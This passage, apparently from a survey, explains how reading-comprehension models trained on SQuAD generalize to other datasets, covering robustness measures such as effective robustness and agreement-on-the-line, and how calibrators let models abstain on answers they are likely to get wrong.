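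Apple's team also improved its results by training on text without an answer, although every question in the competition had one. BERT can process only 512 tokens at a time, so the baseline splits a long passage into overlapping windows and returns the highest-scoring span from any of them. It is trained only on windows that contain the answer, so it never learns to give low scores to spans in other windows, and at test time it may return a wrong answer from one of those. Adding windows without answers to the training data, and letting the model give no answer, raised F1 by up to 1.5 points on the six unseen datasets with development questions and by up to 4 on the six training datasets.

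The team from 42Maru and Samsung used domain-adversarial training, in which a second network, the discriminator, tries to identify the dataset an example came from using the numbers inside the question-answering model. The main model learns both to answer the question and to make the discriminator fail, so the training is adversarial without using misleading sentences. If the main model succeeds, its internal numbers no longer reveal the dataset, and the hope is that its way of finding answers will also work on a dataset it has never seen.

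This added 1.9 points to BERT-Base but only 0.4 to BERT-Large. The BERT-Large average combines larger gains and losses on individual datasets. The team's system scored 5.2 points above the baseline on TREC, a set of factual questions with Wikipedia passages, and 6.1 below it on BioASQ. Such losses may occur because some differences between datasets are useful. A model that can't tell a quiz question from a search query can't adjust to the kind of answer each calls for.

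Other additions brought modest gains or none. Training on natural language inference at the same time raised the score of Fuji Xerox's system on the development questions by 0.7 points but didn't improve Baidu's best model. Apple's team made extra training examples by translating text into another language and back, but left them out of the final system because they didn't improve performance.

### Whether more data closes the gap

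A model may do badly on a new dataset because it has seen no examples like it, or because it is a weaker reader in general. Fisch and colleagues tried to separate these causes by fine-tuning the BERT-Large baseline on the development questions of each of the six datasets that had them. If a few examples had brought the baseline level with D-Net, its only problem would have been a lack of suitable data.

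Fine-tuning raised the baseline's average by 4.6 points, less than half of the 11.5-point gap between it and D-Net. The fine-tuned baseline caught up with D-Net on only one dataset, RelationExtraction, which covers a small number of relations that a model can learn from a few examples. WikiHop, where a little training had a large effect, also consists of questions about relations. On the other five datasets, D-Net did better without training on the target questions than the baseline did with it. D-Net also beat the baseline by 7.8 points on new questions from the six training datasets, which suggests that D-Net was simply a stronger model.

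However, the fine-tuning sets were small, ranging from 674 questions for RACE to 2,948 for RelationExtraction. The experiment doesn't rule out that the baseline would have caught up if it had been fine-tuned on 50,000 questions.

Miller and colleagues also tested several MRQA systems on their SQuAD-style questions about Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. They compared each system's score with the score expected of a model trained only on SQuAD that did equally well on SQuAD. Delphi, the best MRQA system they tested, scored well above what was expected and had higher F1 scores on both sources than any SQuAD-only model. Many of the other systems scored at or near the expected level, although they had trained on the same six datasets.

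Two pairs of models with nearly equal SQuAD scores illustrate the difference.

| Exact match | Training | SQuAD | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Six datasets | 89.6 | 77.9 | 75.7 |
| XLNet-123 | SQuAD | 89.6 | 73.8 | 72.2 |
| Adv. Train | Six datasets | 80.1 | 62.2 | 59.8 |
| BERT-COMPOUND | SQuAD | 80.7 | 62.8 | 59.9 |

Delphi scored about 4 points higher than XLNet-123 on both Reddit and Amazon, roughly half the gap between XLNet-123 and humans. The domain-adversarial system did no better than a SQuAD model of similar strength, so extra datasets alone were not enough. Delphi's advantage may come from its choice of training examples, the windows without answers, or the way XLNet uses varied data. Nobody has tested this on Reddit and Amazon by removing these parts one at a time.

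### Generating questions about the new text

A company with thousands of documents but few questions about them can generate questions with a language model. The model is fine-tuned on SQuAD to take a passage and an answer and produce a question. The company runs it on its own documents, filters out the bad questions and trains the SQuAD-trained question-answering model on the rest.

Generated questions often don't match their answers, so the choice of filter matters. One common filter, round-trip consistency, gives each question to an existing question-answering model and keeps the question only if the model returns the intended answer. This removes many faulty questions, but also good ones that the model can't answer yet, which may be the ones it would learn most from. Another filter keeps the questions that the generator gave the highest probability.

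Yue and colleagues instead trained a filter to predict how much a question would improve the model. For each question $l$ in a batch $D$, the filter gives a value $v_l$ between 0 and 1, and the program keeps the question with that probability. If $s_l$ is 1 for a question it keeps and 0 for one it drops, the probability of the whole selection $S$ is

$$\pi(S\mid D)=\prod_l v_l^{s_l}(1-v_l)^{1-s_l}$$

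The program then trains the question-answering model briefly on the selected questions and measures the change in exact match, $r$, on a small set of questions that people wrote about the target text. It adjusts the filter in the direction $r\,\nabla\log\pi(S\mid D)$, which makes selections that raised exact match more likely and those that lowered it less likely. It then restores the question-answering model to its earlier state and repeats with another batch. After 2,000 rounds, the filter scores all the generated questions, and the researchers keep the top 60%.

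They started from BERT-base trained on SQuAD and adapted it to four datasets, using 1,000 human-written questions from each. The table gives F1 scores. Each row with generated questions also includes the 1,000 human-written ones.

| Training after SQuAD | NewsQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.2 | 59.1 | 60.3 | 59.3 |
| 1,000 human-written questions | 59.8 | 68.2 | 69.2 | 62.0 |
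| Generated questions, unfiltered | 60.7 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| Generated, round-trip filter | 60.8 | 71.2 | 70.5 | 64.4 |
| Generated, probability filter | 61.2 | 72.1 | 70.5 | 61.7 |
| Generated, learned filter | 61.6 | 73.2 | 71.7 | 68.5 |
| Full target training set, for comparison | 64.6 | 78.1 | 73.9 | 70.3 |

The best method closed about three quarters of the average gap between the SQuAD model and one trained on the full target dataset. But most of its average gain of 10.0 points came from the 1,000 human-written questions, which added 6.1. Unfiltered generated questions added 2.0, and the learned filter added another 2.0. More than half of the filter's contribution came from TriviaQA, where it gained 4.6 points over unfiltered questions. On the other three datasets, it gained between 0.6 and 1.7. The older filters sometimes lowered scores, and on Natural Questions both did worse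 than no filter.

To find out why the learned filter worked better, Yue and colleagues had three people judge 200 generated questions. Of the questions that matched their answers and weren't trivially easy, the learned filter kept 59.3% and the round-trip filter 47.5%. The two filters rejected the other questions about equally well. This supports the suspicion that round-trip consistency discards useful hard questions.

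The method depends on human-written questions at every stage. They train the generator, supply the reward for the filter and, on most of the datasets, provide the model's last round of training. With 10,000 of them, about 15% of a full training set, Yue and colleagues got scores comparable to those from the full set. They also gave the generator the answer for every question. These answers seem to be ones the datasets' creators had already collected, because the number of generated questions exactly matches the size of each original training set. A company starting from unmarked documents would need another program to choose the answers, and its mistakes would make the generated questions worse.

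## What a SQuAD score predicts about performance elsewhere

BERT-Large scores about 12 F1 points lower on Amazon reviews than on SQuAD, but it beats BiDAF on both, so choosing between them by SQuAD score would still give the better model for reviews. Researchers have compared many models' scores on SQuAD and other tests to find out how reliable such choices are.

### Straight lines through the models' scores

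Miller and colleagues plotted each model's F1 on SQuAD against its F1 on each of their new test sets and fitted a straight line to the points. They did the same for Jia and Liang's tests, which add a misleading sentence to the passage.

| Test | Slope of the line | R² |
|---|---|---|
| New Wikipedia | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 |
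| AddOneSent | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| AddSent | 1.51 | 0.73 |

The slope is the expected difference between two models' scores on the new test for each point between them on SQuAD. If one model is 10 points ahead of another on SQuAD, it should be about 13.6 points ahead on Amazon. When the slope is above 1, weaker models lose more points than stronger ones. The slope doesn't give the average loss, because if every model lost the same number of points, the slope would be 1 however large the loss.

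R² is the share of the variation in scores on the new test that the line accounts for. It ranges from 0, if SQuAD scores don't help predict the new scores, to 1, if every model lies exactly on the line. By this measure, SQuAD scores predict well which models do better on ordinary questions about other text. Miller and colleagues list the Amazon ranks of seven well-known models, none of which moved more than four places among the roughly 100 tested.

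However, a high R² comes mostly from large differences between models, and people usually have to choose between models with similar scores. Suppose models typically lie 3 points above or below the Amazon line, by chance and independently of one another. A model 10 points ahead on SQuAD would then score lower on Amazon less than once in 1,000 comparisons. A model 1 point ahead on SQuAD would have an expected lead of only 1.4 points on Amazon, and would score lower there more than a third of the time. This happens at the top of the real ranking, where XLNet leads a tuned version of BERT-Large by 1.8 points on SQuAD but trails it by 0.8 on Amazon.

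The lines for misleading sentences are steeper and fit less well. The poorer fit probably means that models with similar SQuAD scores differ more in how easily a misleading sentence fools them than in how well they do on reviews. AddSent uses each model's worst result, which might make its scores more erratic, but AddOneSent doesn't do this and its fit is only slightly better. The small size of the test is also unlikely to be the reason, because with 1,000 questions chance typically moves a score by less than 2 points, whereas two models 18 points apart on SQuAD should be about 27 apart on AddSent.

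All these comparisons use models trained on SQuAD. *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* (2021) tested whether designs that work better on SQuAD also work better when trained on other datasets, using 20 designs from 2016 to 2020 and 32 question-answering datasets. The designs ranked similarly on datasets with questions written by people, including SQuAD and Natural Questions, even though these datasets differ in their passages and in how people wrote the questions. Years of work on SQuAD therefore seem to have produced generally better designs, even if a model trained on SQuAD loses many points on other tests.

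### The probit scale

A straight line can't describe the relation between two scores over their whole range. The line through the scores of BiDAF and BERT-Large reaches zero on Amazon at a SQuAD score of about 42, so it predicts a negative Amazon score for a model that scores 35 on SQuAD.

Miller and colleagues therefore also plotted the scores on a probit scale, which spreads out scores near 0 and 100. The probit of a score $x$, written as a fraction, is $\Phi^{-1}(x)$, the value with a share $x$ of a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) below it. Scores of 50%, 84% and 97.7% have probits of 0, 1 and 2, so going from 0 to 1 on the probit scale takes 34 points, while going from 1 to 2 takes less than 14.

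| Model | SQuAD F1 | Probit | Amazon F1 | Probit | Loss in points | Loss in probit units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 0.927 | 1.45 | 0.808 | 0.87 | 11.9 | 0.58 |
| BiDAF | 0.772 | 0.75 | 0.562 | 0.16 | 21.0 | 0.59 |

BiDAF lost almost twice as many points as BERT-Large, but the two losses are nearly equal on the probit scale. The slope between the models is (0.87 − 0.16) / (1.45 − 0.75), or about 1.0, on that scale and 1.6 in ordinary points.

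One would expect this if moving to Amazon reviews made every question harder by the same amount. In a simplified case, the questions' difficulties follow a bell curve, and a model answers every question whose difficulty is below its ability. If all the difficulties rise by 0.59, a model starts to miss the questions that were just below its ability. BiDAF loses more questions than BERT-Large because its ability is near the middle of the curve, where questions are plentiful, while BERT-Large's is in the tail. Real questions and models are more complicated, but the example shows how a gap can shrink without the better model handling unfamiliar text any better.

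With a constant loss of 0.59, a five-point gain on SQuAD corresponds to a larger gain on Amazon when the model starts from a higher score. A model that improves from 70 to 75 on SQuAD gains 6 points on Amazon, while one that improves from 90 to 95 gains almost 10.

Fitting on the probit scale raised R² from 0.89 to 0.94 on Amazon and from 0.73 to 0.82 on AddSent. It made little difference for Wikipedia and the Times, where a straight line already fitted well. Over all the models, the probit slopes are 0.95 for Amazon and 0.99 for AddSent. They are lower for the Times (0.89), Reddit (0.84) and new Wikipedia articles (0.83), so on those sets stronger models lost slightly more than weaker ones by this measure. On the Wikipedia set, disputable reference answers may be lowering the highest scores.

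Models that score higher on SQuAD lose fewer points on Amazon than weaker models do, but they lose about as much in probit units. Whether they are also more robust therefore depends on the scale used to measure the drop.

### Effective robustness

To separate robustness from general accuracy, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, compared each model with others that were equally accurate on the original test. In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% on new images and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second model started 10 points ahead but is only 1 point better on the new images.

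Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be the accuracy of model $f$ on the original test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the new one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the accuracy on the new test that a line through ordinary models predicts for a model with original accuracy $x$. Effective robustness is the difference between the actual and predicted accuracy:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

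A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however many points it loses.

The constant loss of 0.59 probit units can serve as a rough $\beta$ for Amazon, though it comes from only two models. The table applies it to five other models and to the people who took Miller and colleagues' tests.

| | SQuAD F1 | Predicted Amazon F1 | Actual Amazon F1 | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
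| Jenga | 82.8 | 63.9 | 64.1 | +0.2 |
| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 68.6 | 69.2 | +0.6 |
| Tuned BERT-Large | 93.3 | 81.8 | 82.5 | +0.7 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.2 | 85.7 | +0.5 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 85.6 | 81.7 | −3.9 |
| People | 95.1 | 85.6 | 92.1 | +6.5 |

Four of the five models score within a point of the prediction, despite very different designs. XLNet scores below it, probably because of the same fault that sharply lowered its exact-match scores outside Wikipedia. People score far above the prediction.

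By the same calculation, BERT-large and BiDAF both fell by 1.09 on the probit scale under AddSent, although BERT-large lost 30 points and BiDAF lost 41. BERT-large's smaller point loss is therefore what we would expect from its higher SQuAD score. The RoBERTa-large model in *InfoBERT* fell by only 0.90, to 72.9 F1, whereas a fall of 1.09 would have left it at 66.4. RoBERTa's longer pretraining may have made it harder to mislead, but the comparison is rough because the scores come from different papers.

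### Over 350 models on 15 other datasets

The largest study of effective robustness in question answering is *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, by Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues. They tested more than 350 models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, on SQuAD, Miller and colleagues' four test sets and 11 datasets from the MRQA competition. They plotted each model's average F1 on the 15 other datasets against its SQuAD score, using a logit scale (which has nearly the same effect as the probit). Their baseline was a line fitted to the models they had fully fine-tuned on SQuAD.

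Most of the differences between models had no clear effect on effective robustness:

- **Architecture.** BERT and similar models read a whole text at once, GPT-2 and similar models predict one word after another, and T5 combines the two approaches. When all of them had the same kind of span-picking layer, they lay on the same line.
- **Size.** Within the BERT and GPT-2 families, larger models had no consistent advantage.
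- **Parameter-efficient tuning.** People had hoped that adjusting only a few parameters would preserve more general ability, but the models did no better than fully fine-tuned ones.
- **Robustness methods.** RXF and FreeLB, two training methods related to the small shifts in word vectors that Yang and colleagues used, didn't lift models above the line either.

Larger models usually score higher on both SQuAD and other text, so someone who wants a model for customer reviews would usually benefit from a larger one. The improvement on other text is about as large as the gain on SQuAD would suggest, so larger models move up along the line.

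Models that had learned little or nothing from SQuAD did better on the other datasets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. Some answered from a prompt that contained only the passage and question (zero-shot inference), and others also saw one or four worked examples from SQuAD in the prompt (in-context learning). Neither method changes the model's parameters.

Among models fine-tuned on only 16 to 1,024 SQuAD questions, those with a new span-picking layer scored close to what their SQuAD results would ordinarily predict on other tests, while those that generated the answer as text, as they had learned to do in pretraining, scored higher than predicted. When Awadalla and colleagues trained GPT models on more questions, SQuAD scores rose but effective robustness, the margin by which a model beats that prediction, fell.

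The best fully fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but the two scored about the same on the other datasets. The in-context model has much higher effective robustness only because its SQuAD score is lower, so someone choosing a model for the other datasets would have no reason to prefer either.

### How much the average conceals

The average covers datasets as different as biomedical abstracts, film plots and school textbooks. When plotted separately, 12 of the 15 datasets show the same general pattern.

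On new Wikipedia articles, all the models score nearly as well as on SQuAD, so none can stand out much. On SearchQA's *Jeopardy!* clues, a higher SQuAD score predicts unusually little improvement for fine-tuned models. Zero-shot and in-context models also lose their advantage there, except for the two large models GPT-J and OPT-175B. On DROP's questions about quantities, scores rise slowly until models reach about 70 F1 on SQuAD, then quickly. A straight line through all the models would therefore overestimate some DROP scores and underestimate others, for reasons unrelated to how the models were trained.

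Awadalla and colleagues also cut the test passages to 200 tokens for in-context learning. This leaves the average SQuAD passage whole but removes two thirds of the average NewsQA passage, often including the answer. The cut may therefore make in-context models look less robust than they are on datasets with long passages, and it might be one reason they did poorly on SearchQA.

Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, warn against relying on averages for a similar reason. They studied sample efficiency, or how few training examples a model needs to reach a given score. A model that needs fewer examples might learn fewer patterns specific to the dataset and so do better on other datasets. They trained models on samples of various sizes from SQuAD or Natural Questions, then interpolated between the results to compare models at equal scores.

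In question answering, larger BERT models needed fewer examples to reach a given score on the training dataset, but at equal scores they did no better on average on other datasets. In sentiment analysis, which classifies reviews as positive or negative, the larger models did do better. Pretraining on more text also left average robustness in question answering unchanged, but it helped SQuAD-trained models on BioASQ, the biomedical dataset. A change with almost no average effect can therefore still improve results on the kind of text a user cares about.

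### The effect of pretraining data

Awadalla and colleagues compared architectures using published models that differ in both design and pretraining text. A robust architecture with poor pretraining data could look the same as a weaker one with better data, so the finding that architecture doesn't matter is less certain than one would expect from the number of models tested.

Liu and colleagues controlled pretraining better by using versions of RoBERTa that differed only in how much web text they were pretrained on. But the largest amount was a billion tokens, which is small for a language model, so their result doesn't rule out an effect at larger scales.

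*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the evidence to newer models, including Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, models from the OPT, GPT and Llama families lay on the same line for Miller and colleagues' four test sets, despite different pretraining text. The researchers suspect that the pretraining texts were too similar to produce different lines. One source was an archive of Reddit posts that Miller and colleagues had also used for their Reddit passages. Some of the models may therefore have been trained on this kind of writing, but they had no visible advantage over the others.

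Effective robustness also depends on which models serve as the baseline. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses models trained from scratch, so any benefit of pretraining counts as robustness. Awadalla and colleagues use pretrained models, so their baseline already includes that benefit. The choice probably matters little on Amazon reviews, because BERT-Large and BiDAF lost the same amount in probit units there, and BiDAF has no pretrained language model.

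A more serious problem arises when models have been trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. Each group seemed more robust when the original test came from the other group's dataset. A model tends to score lower on an original test that doesn't match its training data. The line then predicts a lower score for it elsewhere, so its actual score there looks impressive.

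Shi and colleagues' remedy is to predict the new score from both original tests at once. If $x$ and $y$ are a model's accuracies on them, the baseline becomes

$$\beta(x,y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big)$$

where $\mathrm{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, expit is its inverse, and the weights $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ come from fitting the formula to many models. For models trained on LAION, another captioned collection, average effective robustness fell from 6.0 points with ImageNet alone to 0.0 with both tests.

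This evidence all comes from images, but the problem seems likely to affect SQuAD too. A model that answers from a prompt has learned little about SQuAD's conventions, such as how long an answer should be. That lowers its SQuAD score even if it reads as well as a fine-tuned model, and so raises its effective robustness. This may explain part of the advantage that Awadalla and colleagues found. The remedy would be hard to apply to such models because it requires knowing each model's training data, which developers often keep private.

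Liu and colleagues' results are another reason for caution about the advantage of zero-shot models. In their tests on sentiment analysis and natural language inference, zero-shot prompting did no better than the trend for models fine-tuned with prompts, and sometimes did worse. They did not test it on question answering.

### High effective robustness with a low score

A change to a model can raise its effective robustness and still make it worse on every test, if it lowers the original score enough. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, $\tau = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, which is the difference in accuracy on the new test between the changed model $f'$ and the original model $f$. On one test made from video frames, image classifiers with adversarial training had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. The ResNet-50 models among them had an average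 relative robustness of −8.5 points, so on average they scored lower on that test than they would have with ordinary training.

Effective robustness doesn't help someone choose a model once they know how each model scores on the new text. It is more useful to researchers, who want to know whether a method improves robustness in particular or accuracy in general. A method with high effective robustness might also be worth developing further. For example, if in-context models kept their advantage while their SQuAD scores rose to those of fine-tuned models, they would do better on the new text than any fine-tuned model in the study.

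### Predicting a score without marked answers

To fit a line relating SQuAD scores to scores on new text, someone has to write questions about that text and mark many models' answers. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way to avoid the marking. They measured how far two models agree by treating one model's answers as correct and calculating the other's F1. For 99 of Miller and colleagues' models, agreement on SQuAD predicted agreement on Amazon with an R² of 0.94.

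The method depends on the agreement line having nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. A company would run several models on SQuAD and on unlabeled questions about its own text, fit the agreement line, and use it to convert each model's SQuAD score into an estimated score on the company's text.

*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* estimated F1 scores with an average error of about 3.5% of the true score on Reddit and between 3.6% and 4.9% on Amazon, depending on the version of the method. For a model with a true F1 of 80, an error of 3.6% is about 3 points. The best of three methods that rely on the models' own confidence was off by 9.2% on Reddit and 7.3% on Amazon, although it predicted exact match instead of F1.

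Estimating accuracy from how often models agree works only if the models make different mistakes. Copies of one model that share their errors will keep agreeing on unfamiliar text while their accuracy falls, so the estimate will be too high. When the researchers fine-tuned copies of two small language models, varying only the order of the training examples, the estimates for Amazon were off by 10.3%. Starting the span-picking layer from different random values reduced the error to 6.3%.

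The method also fails where SQuAD scores don't predict scores on the other test, as with SearchQA. One sign of this is that the models' agreement rates on the two kinds of text don't fit a line well, which a company can check without marked answers. The researchers still advise against relying on agreement alone, because agreement and accuracy aren't guaranteed to follow the same line on a new kind of text.

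## Knowing when not to answer on unfamiliar text

Agreement between models can help estimate a model's average score on new text, but it doesn't identify which answers are wrong. Selective question answering addresses this by having the model give each answer a confidence score. The system shows the answer if the confidence score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise.

### Coverage and risk

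Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Risk is the share of those answers that are wrong, so accuracy on the answered questions is one minus the risk. For $n$ questions, let $c_i$ be the confidence on question $i$ and let $\ell_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. With a threshold of $\gamma$,

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \gamma] \qquad \text{risk} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \gamma]\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}[c_i \ge \gamma]}$$

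where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model answers ten questions with confidences of 0.98, 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.80, 0.71, 0.64, 0.52, 0.40 and 0.25. The answers at 0.80, 0.64, 0.40 and 0.25 are wrong and the other six are right.

| Threshold | Questions answered | Right answers | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4 | 4 | 40% | 100% |
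| 0.70 | 6 | 5 | 60% | 83% |
| 0.50 | 8 | 6 | 80% | 75% |
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 100% | 60% |

If users need at least 80% accuracy, the system can answer six of the ten questions. Better confidence scores could raise this to seven without changing any answer. If all six right answers ranked above the four wrong ones, six of the seven answers given would be right, an accuracy of 86%. Only the order of the scores matters, because if every score and the threshold were halved, the system would still answer the same questions.

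To compare methods without choosing a threshold, researchers plot risk against coverage and measure the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the average risk across all coverage levels, so lower is better.

### Overconfidence on other datasets

The simplest confidence score is MaxProb, the probability the model assigns to its chosen answer. It usually separates right from wrong answers fairly well on questions like those in the training data. But a span model calculates this probability by comparing spans within one passage, so a high value may mean only that no other span in the passage scored nearly as high.

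*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) compared MaxProb, the probability a model assigns to its top answer, with actual accuracy for a BERT-base model trained on SQuAD. The model's probabilities were lower on other datasets than on SQuAD, but its accuracy fell by more. At a probability of 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% elsewhere.

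The model's probabilities are lower than its accuracy on SQuAD because each training question has one reference answer, whereas the test accepts several. When the researchers also accepted only one answer per question in the test, the probabilities matched the model's accuracy on SQuAD but were still too high on the other datasets.

Overconfidence does the most harm when familiar and unfamiliar questions are mixed. With a threshold of 0.6, the system would show a probably wrong answer to an unfamiliar question and withhold a very likely correct SQuAD answer to which the model gave a probability of 0.59.

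### Training a calibrator

Kamath and colleagues trained a second model, a calibrator, to predict whether the SQuAD model's answer is right. They ran the SQuAD model on 2,000 SQuAD questions it hadn't trained on and 2,000 questions from one other dataset, and recorded which answers were exact matches. They then trained the calibrator, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees), on these records. Its inputs for each question were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the SQuAD model's five highest probabilities.

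The researchers then tested the system on 4,000 SQuAD questions mixed with 4,000 from a third dataset that neither model had seen. They used NewsQA, TriviaQA, SearchQA, HotpotQA and Natural Questions, and averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose one of these as the known dataset and another as the unknown one.

| Source of confidence | AUC | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
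|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 20.5 | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MaxProb, after also training the answering model on the known dataset | 19.6 | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 19.3 | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known dataset | 18.5 | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the SQuAD model's answers | 9.6 | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The SQuAD model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions and an average of 39% of the others, which makes 60% of the mixture. Even with perfect confidence scores, it could therefore answer at most 60/0.8, or 75%, of the questions at 80% accuracy. MaxProb fell 26.7 percentage points short of that limit, and the calibrator recovered 7.8 of them. A calibrator trained only on SQuAD recovered 5.4, so the known non-SQuAD dataset contributed less than a third of the improvement.

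Another way to estimate confidence is test-time dropout, which runs the model repeatedly with different parts of the network switched off at random. Averaging an answer's probability over 30 runs gave 57.5% coverage at 80% accuracy, slightly more than the calibrator, without using any questions from other datasets. Combining dropout with the calibrator raised coverage to 60.0%. But dropout takes about 30 times as much computation per question and requires access to the model's internals.

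Kamath and colleagues also reported how many of the answered questions came from each source. The table shows their figures at 80% accuracy as approximate shares of each half of the test.

| | SQuAD questions answered | Accuracy on these | Unfamiliar questions answered | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | 59% | 92% | 37% | 58% |
| Calibrator | 76% | 89% | 36% | 60% |

The gain in coverage comes entirely from SQuAD questions. Because the calibrator gives lower confidence scores to answers on unfamiliar questions, the system can accept more SQuAD answers without also accepting many wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. The 80% accuracy is an average over both kinds of question, and about two in five of the answers the system gives to unfamiliar questions are wrong.

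When Kamath and colleagues varied the mixture, the calibrator's advantage almost disappeared if all the questions came from SQuAD or all came from the unfamiliar dataset. Varshney, Mishra and Baral (2022), in *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks*, found a similar result on the same five datasets without SQuAD questions mixed in. A calibrator trained on held-out SQuAD questions had an AUC of 45.9, slightly better than MaxProb's 46.7. A calibrator that read the full text with its own BERT model did far worse, at 60.3. The calibrator therefore seems to help mainly by correcting how the model's confidence compares between sources, and much less by finding the wrong answers within one source.

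### What the calibrator uses

Kamath and colleagues removed the calibrator's features to see which ones mattered. Coverage at 80% accuracy fell from 56.1% to 24.6% without any of the probabilities, and to 51.7% without passage length. Removing answer length made almost no difference. Longer passages contain more possible answers, and length is also a clue to which dataset a passage came from.

Adding the question's length or the number of words it shares with the passage didn't help. The researchers suggest that these features mean different things in different datasets. A long SQuAD question may have more words to match with the passage, whereas a long HotpotQA question may join two conditions that a SQuAD model can't combine.

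The calibrator beat MaxProb for every pair of datasets, and by a wider margin when the two were similar. TriviaQA and SearchQA, which both use web snippets, helped each other most, and NewsQA helped with both. No other dataset helped much with HotpotQA, probably because its questions require combining information from different paragraphs.

Some of the calibrator's apparent mistakes come from the scoring. The researchers examined 100 answers marked wrong despite high confidence, using NewsQA as the known dataset and TriviaQA as the unknown one. In 62 of them, the answer was a valid alternative or differed slightly from the reference span. Of 100 answers marked right despite low confidence, 25 came from passages that didn't contain enough evidence for the answer. These samples came from the most extreme errors, so they don't give the overall rate of scoring problems, but the calibrator is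 probably somewhat more accurate than its measured results indicate.

### Unfamiliar questions, wrong answers and missing answers

A system could instead detect unfamiliar questions and abstain on all of them. Even with a perfect detector, it would answer only the SQuAD half of Kamath and colleagues' mixture, with 81% accuracy. It would withhold every answer to an unfamiliar question, even though 39% of those answers are right, and it couldn't raise accuracy to 90% because it couldn't tell which SQuAD answers were more likely to be right. The researchers trained a detector with the calibrator's features and training questions, and used its estimated probability that a question came from SQuAD as the confidence score. At 80% accuracy, this method could answer only 37.9% of questions, ten points below MaxProb.

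Rajpurkar and colleagues included unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 to teach models to abstain, but training on it didn't solve the problem either. On SQuAD 2.0, a model should abstain when the passage doesn't contain the answer. In selective question answering, it should also abstain when the passage contains the answer but the model has chosen the wrong span. Kamath and colleagues' calibrator had nearly the same AUC with a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 (18.4) as with one trained on version 1.1 (18.5). The calibrator was also poor at recognising unanswerable questions, scoring 54.0 exact match on SQuAD 2.0, compared with 48.9 for always abstaining.

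Training on SQuAD 2.0 changes how models respond to misleading sentences. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) added sentences like those in AddOneSent to passages with answerable questions. A RoBERTa model trained on SQuAD 1.1 then changed from a right answer to a wrong one on 24.5% of the questions. One trained on SQuAD 2.0 did this on only 8.0%, but it changed from a right answer to abstaining on another 20.5%.

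The SQuAD 2.0 model has a lower F1 score, 58.0 compared with 70.5, because abstaining on an answerable question scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. When Tran and colleagues made it answer every question, it scored 75.1. The training had made it better at rejecting the false answer, but often not confident enough to return the true one. Even the version that abstains could be an improvement for a user who would rather have no answer than a wrong one.

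### Confidence when the passage misleads

In *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?*, Ye and Durrett (2021) tested whether a calibrator does better with information about which words influenced the answer. They used LIME, a method that estimates each word's effect on the prediction by rerunning the model with different words hidden. They added up these effects by part of speech, separately for the question and the passage. If the proper nouns in a question have little influence, for example, the model may have overlooked who the question is about.

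Each calibrator was trained on 500 examples from the target dataset. The table gives the F1 of a SQuAD-trained RoBERTa model on all questions and on the quarter of questions with the highest confidence.

| Questions answered | AddSent | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 68.0 | 62.1 | 66.3 |
| Top quarter by MaxProb | 72.4 | 82.1 | 79.7 |
| Top quarter by Kamath and colleagues' features | 81.4 | 82.1 | 80.8 |
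| Top quarter by LIME features | 92.3 | 85.4 | 82.6 |

MaxProb is still useful on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, but on AddSent the model is almost as likely to be wrong when it is confident as when it is not. The LIME features help most on AddSent, perhaps because AddSent usually changes a name, and a model that gives little weight to the name in the question can't detect the change. LIME takes a lot of computation because it has to run the model many times for each question.

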